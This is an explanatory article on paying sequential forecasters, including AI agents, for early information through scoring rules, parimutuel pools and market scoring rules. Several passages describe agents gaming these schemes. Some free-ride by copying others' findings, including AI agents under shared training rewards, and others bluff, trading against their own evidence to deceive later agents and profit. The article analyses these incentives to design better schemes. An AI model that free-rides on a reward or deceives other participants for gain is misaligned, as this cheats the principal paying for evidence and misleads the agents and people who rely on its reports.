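# How to credit early information when several AI agents contribute in sequence

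## Why is early information hard to pay for?

Members of a group often answer a question one after another. Traders in an election market see the current price before they trade, and AI agents on a shared task read the transcript before they add to it. An agent that speaks early may have spent time, money or computation to find something out. Once it has spoken, every later agent has the same information without having to find it. How to pay such a group is a problem in mechanism design, the branch of economics that starts from the behaviour a designer wants and looks for rules under which self-interested participants will choose it.

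*Timely Information from Prediction Markets* (Schoenebeck, Yu and Yu, 2021) describes a model that fits most of what follows. A *principal*, the person or system that asks the question and pays for the answers, first publishes a contract that maps reports and the eventual outcome to payments. Each agent then decides how much effort to make, and effort gives it a chance of getting a *signal*, a piece of private evidence about the answer. The principal sees only the agent's report, not its effort or signal. Once the outcome is known, the principal pays. An agent's utility is its payment minus its effort, and the principal's is the value of the information minus its total payments.

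That last step may never come. Elections and tennis matches produce a clear result on a known date. *Evidence Markets* (Hossain, Andrade and colleagues, 2026) points out that questions such as whether a policy worked, or which of two language models is better at a task, have no such result, and that their answers depend on judgement and evidence. Most payment schemes need the outcome, so the kind of question the principal asks matters a good deal.

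Economists predict what agents will do under a contract by looking for an equilibrium. The relevant kind here is the *perfect Bayesian equilibrium*, a set of strategies and beliefs in which no agent gains by deviating alone and each agent updates its beliefs by Bayes' rule as it sees what others do. This is demanding in a sequence, because an agent has to work out what the earlier reports reveal and what later agents will infer from its own report.

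### Paying a single forecaster

When there is only one agent and the outcome can be observed, a *proper scoring rule* can reward honesty. Under such a rule, the agent's expected payment for a probability forecast is highest when it reports its true belief. The rule is strictly proper if every other forecast has a lower expected payment. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, trace the idea back to at least 1952.

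The usual example is the logarithmic rule, which pays the logarithm of the probability that the agent gave to whatever in fact happened. Suppose the agent believes "yes" has probability p and reports q. Its expected score is

p log q + (1 − p) log(1 − q).

The slope of this expression in q is p/q − (1 − p)/(1 − q), which is zero only at q = p. With base-2 logarithms, scores are in bits, and an agent that believes 80% expects −0.72 if it reports 80%, −0.92 if it exaggerates to 95%, and −1 if it retreats to 50%. The negative scores are harmless because, as Conitzer (2009) notes in *Prediction Markets, Mechanism Design, and Cooperative Game Theory*, the principal can subtract the score of the uninformed forecast, so that an agent with no information earns nothing. The honest 80% forecaster then expects 0.28 bits.

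The rule does not account for where an agent got its belief. This is fine with one forecaster, but it causes the whole difficulty when a second forecaster can read what the first wrote.

### Two test cases

Two small examples are enough to separate most payment schemes.

**Case A.** The answer is yes or no, with a prior of 50%. Two agents each hold a signal that is right 80% of the time, and the signals are independent given the answer. Each positive signal multiplies the odds of "yes" by four, so one raises the probability to 80%, and two raise the odds to 16 to 1, a probability of 16/17 or 94.1%. A third agent has no signal and copies the current forecast. Schoenebeck and colleagues use signals of this form as their running example.

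In Case B, two agents each know one private bit, set by its own fair coin flip, and the answer is "yes" if the bits differ. Knowing one bit leaves the probability of "yes" at 50%, but knowing both determines the answer.

The signals in Case A are *substitutes*, worth less once others are known, and those in Case B are *complements*, worth more once others are known. *Informational Substitutes* (Chen and Waggoner, 2017) gives the example of a commuter deciding whether to take an umbrella. A barometer reading and a look at the clouds are substitutes because she learns less from either one if she already has the other. Temperature and dew point are complements because rain is more likely when the two are close, and she needs both numbers to see whether they are.

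The logarithmic rule lets us quantify this. *False Consensus, Information Theory, and Prediction Markets* (Kong and Schoenebeck, 2022) measures the value of a report by its conditional mutual information with the outcome, which is the average number of bits of uncertainty about the outcome that the report removes, given everything already public.

| | First report | Second report | Third report |
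|---|---|---|---|
| Case A: forecast if both signals are positive | 80% | 94.1% | 94.1% (a copy) |
| Case A: average information added | 0.278 bits | 0.182 bits | 0 |
| Case B: forecast | 50% | 0% or 100% | none |
| Case B: average information added | 0 | 1 bit | none |

These values depend on what the principal wants the information for. In Case A, a principal who only has to pick "yes" or "no" and cares about being right will be right 80% of the time with one signal. A second signal leaves that at 80%, because the principal has to guess when the two disagree. The second signal therefore improves the forecast but not the choice. For this reason, Chen and Waggoner define substitutes and complements relative to a particular decision or scoring rule, never for the signals alone.

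In Case B, the agents can also agree without finding the answer. If they may announce only probabilities, both say 50% and agree at once, even though their combined information determines the answer. Kong and Schoenebeck call this false consensus. The agents can solve Case B only if the first one can state its bit as well as its forecast. Agents that write text can do that, but many payment rules give them no reason to.

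### What a bad payment rule invites

The obvious way to pay a group, giving each agent the score of its own forecast minus the score of the prior, can reward *copying* more than going first with real evidence. Suppose that in Case A both signals are positive and the answer turns out to be "yes". The first agent receives 0.68 bits. The second, whose forecast combines both signals, receives 0.91. The agent with no signal repeats the second forecast and also receives 0.91. This is *free-riding*, which means earning from information that another agent found without adding any. On average, the principal pays a total of 1.20 bits for information worth 0.46, and each further copier adds another 0.46.

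The same arithmetic rewards waiting. Before either agent reports in Case A, each can expect 0.28 bits for reporting first and 0.46 for reporting after the other. If both agents know this, neither has an incentive to report first. A rule that rewards only what a report adds removes the incentive to wait in Case A but not in Case B, where the first bit adds nothing measurable and the second agent to report gets all the credit. A separate theory covers when waiting is an equilibrium, and for which signals.

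A principal might respond by paying only the first agent to bring each piece of information, but that encourages *racing*. Schoenebeck and colleagues describe "courtsiders", whom bettors pay to sit at tennis matches and send them the score a few seconds before it is broadcast. The US Open once ejected 20 of them. They also cite the $300 million fibre-optic cable from New York to Chicago, which cut the round trip for a trading signal from 14.5 to 13.1 milliseconds. In the tennis case, the market would have had the information seconds later anyway, so the money spent on being early brought society almost no benefit.

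Finally, an agent that can act more than once may profit from misleading others. In *Gaming Prediction Markets*, Chen, Dimitrov and colleagues (2009) use the term bluffing for betting against one's own information to exploit the mistakes of those who believe the bet. In an example from Conitzer, a security pays $1 if Xavier's and Yolanda's bits match. Xavier's bit is equally likely to be 0 or 1, and Yolanda's is 1 with probability 51%. If Xavier holds a 1, a match is slightly more likely than not, so he would buy if he were honest. Instead he sells, and Yolanda concludes that he holds a 0. If she holds a 1, she drives the price to zero. The bits do match, so Xavier can now buy securities for almost nothing that will pay $1 each. In this example, the bluff works only if Yolanda does not suspect it and Xavier gets a second turn.

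Reducing one of these temptations can easily create another. Paying generously for late reports leads agents to wait, while paying only for the earliest leads them to race to report first.

### What a good scheme would do

Theorists often judge payment schemes by five properties, including truthful reports, timeliness and the right amount of effort. A scheme is *timely* if each agent does best to report as soon as it has its signal. The right effort is the amount a single planner would choose if it controlled all the agents and weighed the value of the information against the cost of getting it. Free-riding leads to less effort than this, and racing leads to more. Schoenebeck and colleagues credit the ordinary prediction market with truthfulness, at least where each agent reports once, but not with timeliness or the right effort.

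The principal should also avoid paying twice for the same information, a requirement that Conitzer draws from cases where several agents report the same fact. It should also know its maximum total cost in advance. Sequential schemes have an advantage here. A *market scoring rule* pays each agent the score of its forecast minus the score of the forecast before it, so most of the terms cancel in the total. Chen, Dimitrov and colleagues give the maximum loss under the logarithmic version as b log n, where n is the number of possible answers and b is a scale that the principal chooses. For a yes-or-no question, the maximum is b log 2, however many agents take part.

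*An Axiomatic Characterization of Wagering Mechanisms* (Lambert, Langford and colleagues, 2014) sets further requirements. One is budget balance, under which the agents' own stakes fund all the winnings and the principal pays nothing. Another is that a scheme be sybilproof, so that an agent gains nothing by splitting itself into several identities. Under budget balance, nobody can gain unless somebody else risks a loss, so an agent with modest but useful evidence may prefer to stay out. Hossain and colleagues add that agents should find it best to submit all their evidence along with their beliefs. However, their model treats agents as already holding that evidence and so leaves out the work of finding it, which is a large omission for the problem of early information.

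### Why the problem arises for AI agents

When an AI agent searches for information, it uses tokens, the word fragments that language models process and that providers bill for. *SearchHorizonBench* (Ning, Li and Kong, 2026) compared agents that answered from what they had with agents that could search the web first. On 400 test questions, permission to search raised the success rate from 69.38% to 73.56% and increased average token use more than sixfold, from 1,069 to 6,829. An agent that reads another's findings can skip the search. A game in *Steering Emergent Behavior in Multi-Agent LLM Systems via Information Networks* (2026) has the same structure in a simpler form. One agent pays a cost of 8 to try an unknown option, and any agent that observes the result learns what the option is worth.

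Models differ in how they respond to such incentives. *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models* (Malenfant, 2026) describes a game in which an agent can give up a local reward and pay a fee to uncover a hazard that threatens another agent. As the fee rose from 0.15 to 0.40, the share of the time that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol paid it fell from 98.9% to 4.4%. Taken alone, this shows only that Sol responds to the fee, because above 0.30 the pair does better if neither agent pays. A second experiment held the benefit to the group fixed and varied the share that went to the agent doing the work. Sol never paid when that share was just below the agent's break-even point and always paid when it was just above. Anthropic's Fable 5 paid in 97.9% of the decisions where doing so left it worse off, even though it had ranked the payoffs correctly. An equilibrium calculation would therefore describe Sol's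 behavior well in this setting, but not Fable 5's.

Language models also copy earlier answers when they aren't paid to. *When Upstream Messages Override Correct Answers* (Gong, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gave models their own evidence and varied whether they also saw an earlier agent's message. Of 2,667 items the models could solve alone, they got 297 (about 11%) wrong after reading the message, and the rate reached 32% for the worst pairing of model and task. In 77 of the 82 failures examined, the model had adopted the earlier agent's specific wrong answer. The main test model, GPT-4o mini, is old and small, but the pattern also appeared in four newer models. A principal who receives two matching reports may therefore have only one piece of evidence, even when no agent is gaming the rules.

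"Payment" for an AI agent can be simulated money, a score or a training reward. In *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026), ten agents start with $100 each in simulated money, trade in sequence and carry their wealth from one question to the next. Human forecasting sites already keep scores. *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (2025) lists Metaculus as using the logarithmic rule and Good Judgement Open as using the Brier score, which is based on squared error. With a training reward, the agent doesn't have to care about the payment, because training strengthens whatever behaviour earned it.

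The choice of rule matters especially in training. In *Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-Agent Collaboration*, Li, Tian and colleagues (2026) observe that developers often give every agent in a team the same reward for the final answer. An agent that contributed little then receives the same reinforcement as the one that did the work, which can encourage free-riding. In *Training LLMs for Multi-Agent Collaboration with Verifiable Information Rewards*, Chen, Lin and colleagues (2026) instead score each message by how much it raises the probability that teammates should give to the correct option. A fact that raises this probability from 1/4 to 1/2 for two listeners scores two bits, before adjustments, and repeating what everyone knows scores zero. They can compute this because their training task uses a table of ratings in which every fact can be checked and the correct answer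 is known. Even so, they encountered a problem similar to Case B, in which a true rating can point listeners away from the best option until the other ratings arrive. They do not penalise the agent that shares such a rating, but the information score gives that agent no positive credit for speaking early.

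## Can a shared betting pool reward those who bet first?

A *parimutuel pool* is a betting scheme in which those who backed the right answer divide all the stakes in proportion to their bets. Racetracks adopted it in the nineteenth century, and most of what researchers know about behaviour in such pools comes from horse races. It appeals to a principal because agents risk something on their answers, the fraction of the money on each answer serves as a forecast, and the operator takes no risk, since it only hands the losers' stakes to the winners. But an early bet and a late bet on the same answer earn the same return.

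### The payout formula

Let Y and N be the amounts on "yes" and "no" when betting closes. If the answer turns out to be "yes", each unit staked on Yes receives

(Y + N) / Y

and each unit staked on No receives nothing. In an example that Pennock (2004) gives in *A Dynamic Pari-Mutuel Market for Hedging, Wagering, and Information Aggregation*, bettors have put $800 on horse A and $200 on horse B. If A wins, each dollar on A receives 1000/800, or $1.25. Real racetracks first keep a cut, usually about 20% in the United States, which the examples below ignore.

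The formula uses only the final totals, so a bet made an hour before the close earns exactly the same as one made in the last second. Pennock infers that bettors have reason to wait, because new information may arrive and a late bettor has a better idea of the final payout.

Suppose the principal opens a pool by putting 5 units on each side. Somebody has to supply this money, because well-informed agents cannot all profit at one another's expense. An agent then pays for a signal like those in Case A, comes to believe "yes" with probability 80%, and bets 1 unit on Yes. There are now 6 units on Yes out of 11, so its expected profit is

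0.8 × 11/6 − 1 = 0.47.

A second agent with no evidence sees the bet and copies it. With 7 of the 12 units now on Yes, each agent expects a profit of 0.8 × 12/7 − 1 = 0.37. If the signal cost 0.40 to find, the copying turns the first agent's small gain into a small loss, while the copier keeps the full 0.37.

Further copying makes this worse. Once agents have put 15 units on Yes, 20 of the pool's 25 units are on Yes, and nobody expects any profit. The forecast is exactly right, at 80%, but the agent that paid for the evidence has lost what it paid. On average, the principal pays nothing for the forecast, but only as long as some agent is willing to find evidence at a loss.

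The first agent could bet more than 1 unit. If nobody can respond, its best bet is 5 units, which earns an expected profit of 1.00. If it bets early, a second agent can infer its belief and choose the best stake in reply. The first agent should then bet about 5.7 units, for an expected profit of 0.42, while the second bets 3.9 units and expects 0.29. The first agent earns more than its copier because it has already taken much of the available profit. But it would earn more than twice as much by betting in the last second, when nobody has time to copy it.

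If both agents instead know about the 80% from the start, neither has a secret to protect. Each would get 0.40 by betting simultaneously, 0.42 by going first and 0.29 by going second, so each would rather go first. An agent in a pool may therefore hurry or wait, depending on whether its rivals already know what it knows.

### Who hurries and who waits

Ottaviani and Sørensen's *The Timing of Parimutuel Bets* (2006) analyses these two forces in separate models. Both models have two horses, a known closing time and a board that displays the running totals, and nobody can withdraw a bet. Outsiders who bet for fun supply the money that informed bettors can win, as the principal's 5 units did above.

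In the first model, a few large bettors have the same information, and each chooses when to bet and how much. In equilibrium, either all of them bet in the first period or all but one do. Ottaviani and Sørensen point out that the game is a form of Cournot competition, in which firms choose how much to produce and the total sets a single price for all of them. A bettor that commits to a large stake early leaves its rivals less to gain from betting, just as a firm that commits early to a large quantity leaves its rivals less to gain from producing.

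The second model has a very large number of small bettors, each with a private signal and a single unit to bet, which is too little to affect the odds. In one equilibrium everybody waits until the last period, and in a symmetric race this is the only equilibrium. The proof supposes that some bettors act on their signals early. With so many of them, the betting totals would reveal the winner, and everyone who had waited would bet on it. Early bettors who had backed the loser would have done better to wait, and those who had backed the winner would earn no more than the bettors who waited. Since waiting is never worse and sometimes better, no early bet can carry information.

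That argument depends on the totals revealing the winner outright, which they would not do with five or ten agents. Agents would still have a weaker reason to wait, because an early bet on one horse attracts later money to that horse and away from the other, and both shifts reduce what the early bettor wins.

Every agent waits to see what the others know, so nobody reveals anything and nobody manages to free-ride. They all bet at the same moment, using only their own signals. This is a poor result for agents that are supposed to build on one another's findings. In Case B, where each private bit is worthless without the other, nobody would have a reason to bet at all.

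Neither model quite describes an AI agent with its own budget and its own findings. Such an agent is both large and privately informed, so it has a reason to hurry and a reason to wait. Ottaviani and Sørensen leave that combination to future research. In the example with 5 units on each side, the reason to wait is much stronger, with 1.00 against 0.42, but an agent that expected a rival to find the same evidence within minutes might still bet early.

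A principal could also keep the closing time secret. Bettors would then have to weigh the value of waiting against the chance of missing out. Ottaviani and Sørensen expect some of them to bet before the actual close, revealing part of what they know. Pennock suggests a random stopping rule for the same reason. These rules make delay risky but don't make early information more valuable to the agent that has it.

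### What racetracks show

Racetrack bettors do bet late. In one set of American data that Ottaviani and Sørensen cite, roughly half the money arrived in the last three minutes. Ottaviani and Sørensen also rely on *Racetrack Betting and Informed Behavior* by Asch, Malkiel and Quandt (first published in 1982, reprinted in 2008), which found that late changes in the odds at Atlantic City, New Jersey, predicted the order of finish very well. Asch and his co-authors suggested that people with inside information bet late to give the public less time to use that information.

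The best recent evidence comes from Japanese horse racing. *Are Final Market Prices Sufficient for Information Aggregation?* (Hanyu, Ishii and colleagues, 2025) uses odds at five-minute intervals for races that the Japan Racing Association ran from 2004 to 2023. The data contain 894,127 observations, each for one horse in one race. Only about a quarter of the money was in the pool 20 minutes before the start, and nearly half came in the last five minutes.

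They then compared horses that had reached the same final odds by different routes. If the final odds contained everything bettors knew, these horses would have the same average return. But a horse whose odds had fallen by 10% in the last five minutes, because money was arriving on it, returned about 3.6 yen more per 100 yen staked than a horse with the same final odds and no late movement (a regression coefficient of −0.356). When Hanyu and colleagues measured the change over the last 10, 15 or 20 minutes, the coefficient shrank to −0.167, −0.105 and −0.070. Movements in earlier five-minute windows had no systematic relation to returns.

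So the late money was better informed, and the final odds did not move far enough in response. This fits the theory of simultaneous last-minute betting, in which each informed bettor bets before seeing what the others do. By the time the totals show that many of them liked the same horse, the pool has closed. Bettors cannot easily profit from this, because they have to bet before the final odds are known.

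The same process helps explain the *favourite–longshot bias*, the tendency of pools to put too much money on unlikely winners and too little on likely ones. Once Hanyu and colleagues accounted for movements in the last five minutes, the estimated bias fell by about a quarter. Their further tests of this information-based theory gave mixed results. As the theory predicts, the bias was weaker on very wet tracks, where private knowledge about a horse should be less useful. Contrary to the theory, it was no stronger in races with more money in the pool.

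This evidence is limited because odds data do not show who bet or when they learned anything. A bettor who had known something all day and kept quiet would look the same in the data as one who noticed a limp three minutes before the start, but only the first failed to report early information. To tell them apart, a researcher has to know when each person received a signal, which is possible in a laboratory.

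### Drawing bets forward in the laboratory

Plott, Wit and Yang (2003) ran an experiment with shared betting pools in *Parimutuel betting markets as information aggregation devices*. In its harder version, the computer picked one of six letters as the winner. Each participant saw three random draws from an urn of 15 balls, five with the winning letter and two with each of the others. Two matching draws made a letter about 49% likely to be the winner, and three made it about 76% likely. Participants saw their draws before betting opened, so anyone who delayed betting chose to wait.

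Plott, Wit and Yang found that the pool combined information to some extent, but that bluffing and waiting interfered. Their pool closed at a random time, but the threat of an unexpected close was not enough to prevent either.

Their original data are lost. *Understanding the Plott-Wit-Yang Paradox* (Kálovcová and Ortmann, 2009) reports a repeat of the experiment with 109 students, which again closed betting at a random time between two and five minutes after the start. In pilot sessions, some participants waited for most of the round and then put all their money on whichever letter the others had made the favourite. This was very profitable because the favourite usually won, but it kept these participants' own evidence out of the pool.

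To discourage copying, Kálovcová and Ortmann paid participants for four randomly chosen rounds rather than the average of all 16, so a copier ran a real risk that one of their few losing rounds would count. This depends on people disliking risk, and there is no reason to assume it would deter an AI agent that maximises its average score. Even in the main sessions, participants followed the public odds more closely than their own draws, especially when the two disagreed. The final odds were only slightly closer to the ideal forecast than if everybody had bet on private evidence alone. On a scale where 0 is a perfect match and 1 is no overlap, the distance was 0.495, compared with 0.515 for private evidence alone.

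Axelrod, Kulick and colleagues (2007) tried to discourage delay by raising the ticket price over time. In *Design Improved Parimutuel-type Information Aggregation Mechanisms*, they kept the six letters and the urn, but the price rose by one franc (the experimental currency) every second, from 90 francs to 210, and betting closed after two minutes. Every ticket on the winning letter received the same payout, so one bought at the start netted 120 francs more than one bought at the end. They also added a bonus to the pool. In some rounds, before announcing the winner, they opened a second pool on the same letter with the same private draws.

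| | How often the favourite won |
|---|---|
| A participant with two matching draws | about 51% |
| Rising-price pool, single round | about 71% |
| All participants' draws combined | about 98% |

The pool did much better than a typical participant but fell well short of what the group's combined information allowed. The few participants with three matching draws picked the winner about as well as the pool did. When there was a second pool, the favourite–longshot bias disappeared, with the favourite attracting 73% of the tickets on average and winning 71% of the time.

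Axelrod and colleagues conclude that the rising price helped improve on the 2003 experiment, and their odds on the favourite were higher than before by a statistically significant margin. The evidence that the favourite won more often is much weaker. Only one of the comparisons was significant, and it came from the second pools, which combined the rising price with a repeat of the betting. The price was also not the only change from 2003, because the new design replaced a random closing time with a fixed one.

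A rising price has a more basic limitation as a way of crediting early information, because it rewards speed whether or not the buyer has found anything. An agent with no evidence that buys in the first second also pays 90 francs. An agent that copies a well-informed purchase one second later pays only one franc more than the agent it copied. People in a laboratory may need half a minute to notice and act on a change in the odds, but software does not. Adding the second pool improves the forecast but makes the assignment of credit worse, because everyone can bet again in a new pot after reading the results of the first.

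*A Pari-Mutuel-Like Mechanism for Information Aggregation* (Gillen, Plott and Shum, 2017) describes a long-running field test at the chip maker Intel of a design from this line of laboratory work, with incentives intended to support timely reports. Another option is to ask bettors to state their beliefs as well as bet. In *Information Aggregation and Beliefs in Experimental Parimutuel Betting Markets*, groups of eight people with private signals bet in sequence, and the odds were more accurate when they also had to state how likely each outcome was.

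### A pool whose prices move

Pennock proposed a different fix, the *dynamic parimutuel market*, a pool whose share prices change with each purchase. Winners still divide the money, but in proportion to the shares they hold. Prices depend on what others have bought rather than on time. Yes shares become more expensive as agents buy them, so an agent that buys Yes before others do gets more shares for its money.

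Pennock worked out several price rules, but later theory mostly uses a simpler one. *Bluffing and Strategic Reticence in Prediction Markets* (Chen, Reeves and colleagues, 2007) describes this rule, which keeps the two prices in the same ratio as the two share counts. With y Yes shares and n No shares outstanding, and the scale set to 1, the rule is as follows.

- **Total money in the pool:** √(y² + n²). A buyer pays the increase in this total that its purchase causes.
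- **Current price of a Yes share:** y / √(y² + n²), the rate at which the total rises as y rises.
- **Payoff of a Yes share if the answer is "yes":** √(y² + n²) / y, using the final share counts. This is all the money divided by the number of winning shares.
- **Implied probability of "yes":** y² / (y² + n²), the price divided by the payoff. A buyer with this belief would expect to break even if trading stopped now.

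The formulas only work when some shares are already outstanding, so the principal has to start the pool with some. The most it can lose is what it pays for them. Suppose it starts with one share on each side, which costs √2, or about 1.41, and agents then buy Yes shares one at a time.

| Yes and No shares | Cost of the latest share | Implied probability | Payoff per share if "yes" | First buyer's profit if "yes" |
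|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 1 | – | 50% | 1.41 | – |
| 2 and 1 | 0.82 | 80% | 1.12 | 0.30 |
| 3 and 1 | 0.93 | 90% | 1.05 | 0.23 |
| 4 and 1 | 0.96 | 94.1% | 1.03 | 0.21 |

The first buyer pays √5 − √2 = 0.82 and the second pays √10 − √5 = 0.93. If trading stops there and the answer is "yes", each share returns √10/3 = 1.05, so the first buyer makes 0.23 and the second 0.13. Unlike the ordinary pool, this one gives the earlier of two identical purchases a larger profit.

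Later purchases still reduce the first buyer's potential profit, from 0.30 before the second purchase to 0.21 after the third. If the answer is "yes", the first buyer keeps at least 0.18 however many agents follow it, because a Yes share never costs more than 1 and never pays less than 1. Some of Pennock's own price rules lack this protection, so an agent that buys at a high price can be right and still lose money.

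The moving price also discourages pure copying. An agent with an 80% belief that expects no later trading should buy exactly one share, which takes the implied probability to 80%. Another agent that copies this belief would then pay 0.93 for a share worth 0.8 × 1.05 = 0.84 to it, so it doesn't buy. In the ordinary pool, an agent that pushed the odds all the way to its own belief would make no profit, because every unit it staked would earn the same final return. With a moving price, it buys the first fractions of a share at lower prices, so it can move the forecast all the way to its belief and still profit.

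*Gaming Dynamic Parimutuel Markets* (Lin and Chen, 2009) reports that an online prediction contest called the Tech Buzz Game used this kind of market, and that the market's implied probabilities gave informative forecasts. That is encouraging, but it does not show whether players reported what they knew as soon as they knew it.

### Holding back when better-informed agents follow

A buyer in a dynamic pool knows the price of a share but not its final payoff. Pennock simplified his analysis by assuming that the current payoff is the best guess of the final one, and acknowledged that he could not prove this followed from rational trading. The assumption is generally false when later agents are well informed. A Yes share pays only if the answer is "yes", and in that case later agents with good evidence will tend to buy Yes too, diluting the earlier buyer's share.

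Chen and colleagues consider an extreme case of this. One agent believes "yes" with probability p, above one half, and trades once in a pool that starts with one share on each side. A second agent, who knows the answer, trades after it. If the answer is "yes", the second agent buys so many Yes shares that each one pays almost exactly 1. The first agent therefore values a Yes share at p and buys only while the price is below p. The implied probability is the square of the price, so the first agent stops buying when the implied probability reaches p² rather than p.

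An agent that is 80% sure thus buys a third of a share and leaves the market at 64%. The opening price is 1/√2, about 0.707, so an agent that is less than 70.7% sure buys nothing, and the group never learns what that agent knew. Chen and colleagues note that a market which stays open after the truth comes out has this structure. So does a task on which a much stronger agent, or one that can check the answer, always speaks last. A principal can avoid the first case by closing the pool before the truth comes out, but in the second it may want the stronger agent's answer.

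Lin and Chen replace the all-knowing successor with one whose signal may be wrong. Their two agents have independent signals given the answer, as in Case A, and each trades once. If the market starts at 50%, there is an equilibrium in which the first agent trades on its true signal whenever it trades, and the second agent correctly infers that signal from the trade. The first agent calculates the average payoff of a share over every signal the second agent might have. It buys until the price reaches that average, or doesn't trade if the average is below 1/√2.

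How much evidence is lost this way depends on the second agent's accuracy. If the second agent is right 80% of the time, the first stays out of the pool only if its own signal is right less than about 55% of the time. As the second agent's accuracy approaches 100%, that threshold rises to the 70.7% that Chen and colleagues found. When the first agent stays out, the second bets on its own signal alone, and the final forecast leaves out the first agent's evidence.

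In Case A, where both signals are right 80% of the time, both agents trade. The first moves the market to 78.5%, just short of its true belief, and the second moves it to the correct combined forecast. By Lin and Chen's formulas, the first agent expects a profit of 0.065 and the second expects 0.073. The second expects more because the pool contains more shares by the time it arrives, so it can trade a larger quantity for the same movement in the odds. The moving price removes the reward for copying without evidence, but an agent with evidence would still choose to go second in this sequence if it could, so the scheme is not timely, even for signals that are substitutes.

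However, Lin and Chen prove that honesty fails for some starting probabilities, even when each agent trades only once. Suppose Yes starts so cheap that the first agent wants to buy it whichever signal it has. With a strong signal, it can buy only the smaller amount that a weak signal would justify. If this fools the second agent, that agent also buys less Yes, so each of the first agent's shares pays more. Unlike Xavier in the earlier bluffing example, the first agent doesn't need a second turn to profit.

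If the first agent gets a second turn, it can profit from deception even when the pool starts at 50%. In Lin and Chen's example, the first agent's signal is right 60% of the time and the second agent's 80%, and the first agent trades again after the second. If the first agent's signal favours "yes", it does better to trade as though the signal favoured "no", provided that the second agent takes that trade as honest.

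With one share on each side at the start, an honest trade on a 60% signal earns the first agent an expected profit of only 0.0025. If it buys No instead, the second agent misreads the evidence and leaves Yes too cheap, whatever its own signal was. The first agent then buys Yes at that price, and its two trades together earn about 0.013, roughly five times as much. A weak signal makes the bluff attractive because the agent gives up little honest profit to attempt it. This shows that honest trading by both agents is not an equilibrium, but it does not show what would happen if the second agent expected to be deceived.

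Much of this trouble arises because the value of a share isn't set until the pool closes. A market scoring rule instead fixes an agent's payoff under each possible answer when the agent reports. Lin and Chen point out that an agent with only one turn then does best to report truthfully, whoever comes after it.

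## What does an agent earn if it is paid for improving the group's forecast?

The economist Robin Hanson designed the market scoring rule to overcome the limits of two older tools, scoring rules and betting markets. An ordinary scoring rule gets an honest forecast out of one person, but ten people give the principal ten forecasts and no agreed way to combine them. A betting market produces a single forecast, but it needs people who are willing to bet against each other. If one agent knows something and all the others know that they don't, nobody will bet against it. Hanson (2003), in *Combinatorial Information Market Design*, combined the two by letting anyone use the scoring rule, provided that they pay off the last person who used it.

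### The rule and its cost

The principal first publishes a starting forecast. Any agent may then replace the current forecast with a new one. When the answer comes out, each agent receives

S(new, outcome) − S(old, outcome),

where S is a proper scoring rule, "new" is the agent's forecast and "old" is the one it replaced. An agent that repeats the current forecast gets exactly zero, whatever the answer. An agent that makes the forecast worse has to pay, so Hanson requires some proof that it can, such as a deposit equal to the most it could lose.

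Under the logarithmic version, the payment is b log(new/old), where old and new are the forecast probabilities of the correct answer before and after the agent's update. The scale b converts this into money. With base-2 logarithms and b set at $100, an agent that doubles the probability of the correct answer earns $100. The examples below set b to 1, so all payments are in bits.

Each agent's score appears again, with a minus sign, in the next agent's payment. If agents make T reports after the starting forecast r₀, the principal's total bill is

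[S(r₁) − S(r₀)] + [S(r₂) − S(r₁)] + … + [S(r_T) − S(r_{T−1})] = S(r_T) − S(r₀),

with every score taken at the actual outcome. Mathematicians call a sum that collapses in this way telescoping. The principal pays only for the total improvement between the first forecast and the last, and a hundred copiers add nothing to the bill. An agent also gains nothing by splitting one move into several smaller ones.

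If the principal starts by giving each of n possible answers a probability of 1/n, the starting logarithmic score is b log(1/n), or −b log n. The final score can't be above zero, because no probability exceeds 1. The principal therefore pays at most 0 − (−b log n) = b log n, and pays that much only if the final forecast puts 100% on the right answer. With b = 1, this limit is 1 bit for a yes-or-no question and 10 bits for a question with 1,024 possible answers. For the quadratic rule, *A Utility Framework for Bounded-Loss Market Makers* (Chen and Pennock, 2012) gives a limit of b(n − 1)/n, which stays below b however many answers there are.

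Hanson advises the principal to open the forecast at its own belief. Suppose the principal already believes "yes" with probability 90%. If it opens at 50%, an agent that shares this belief can move the forecast to 90% and expect to earn 0.53 bits for telling the principal nothing new. If it opens at 90%, the expected total payment is at most the entropy of the principal's belief, a measure of how uncertain it is, which here is 0.47 bits. In the worst case, the answer is "no", the agents find that out, and the principal pays log 10, or 3.32 bits.

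### Why a single report should be honest

Take an agent that gives each answer i a probability pᵢ. It finds a current forecast of rᵢ and reports qᵢ. Its expected payment is

b Σ pᵢ log qᵢ − b Σ pᵢ log rᵢ.

The agent has no control over the second term, because somebody else has already made that report. It can only maximise the first term, which is its expected score under the ordinary logarithmic rule. Hossain and colleagues give a short proof that honesty does this for any number of answers. Switching from the honest report p to some other report q changes the first term by b Σ pᵢ log(qᵢ/pᵢ). Jensen's inequality states that an average of logarithms is never more than the logarithm of the average, so

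Σ pᵢ log(qᵢ/pᵢ) ≤ log Σ pᵢ(qᵢ/pᵢ) = log Σ qᵢ = log 1 = 0.

The two sides are equal only when q = p, so every dishonest report lowers the expected payment. Discarding the second term is valid for any proper scoring rule.

An honest agent expects to earn b Σ pᵢ log(pᵢ/rᵢ). Chen and colleagues point out in *Gaming Prediction Markets* that this is b times the relative entropy, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. It is zero when the agent agrees with the current forecast and positive otherwise, so any agent whose belief differs from the forecast can expect to profit from reporting it.

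The proof assumes that the agent cares only about its expected payment and reports once. If it will report again, it may want to influence what other agents do in between, and then it can earn more by waiting or bluffing.

The agent's belief must also account for what earlier reports reveal. Schoenebeck and colleagues prove that this is easy when signals are independent given the answer, as in Case A. An agent then needs only the current forecast and its own signal, and can ignore the sequence of reports that produced the forecast.

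### Payments in Case A

The table shows the payments in bits when the first agent's signal is positive. If that signal is negative, the figures are the same with "yes" and "no" swapped.

| Second signal and answer | How often | First agent | Second agent | Copier | Principal pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive, "yes" | 64% | 0.68 | 0.23 | 0 | 0.91 |
| Positive, "no" | 4% | −1.32 | −1.77 | 0 | −3.09 |
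| Negative, "yes" | 16% | 0.68 | −0.68 | 0 | 0 |
| Negative, "no" | 16% | −1.32 | 1.32 | 0 | 0 |
| Average | | 0.28 | 0.18 | 0 | 0.46 |

When both signals are positive and the answer is "yes", the first agent earns almost three times as much as the second for evidence of the same quality. Averaged over all possible outcomes, the first agent earns 0.28 bits and the second earns 0.18. Each average equals the amount of information that the agent's report adds, which Kong and Schoenebeck prove is always the case under the logarithmic rule.

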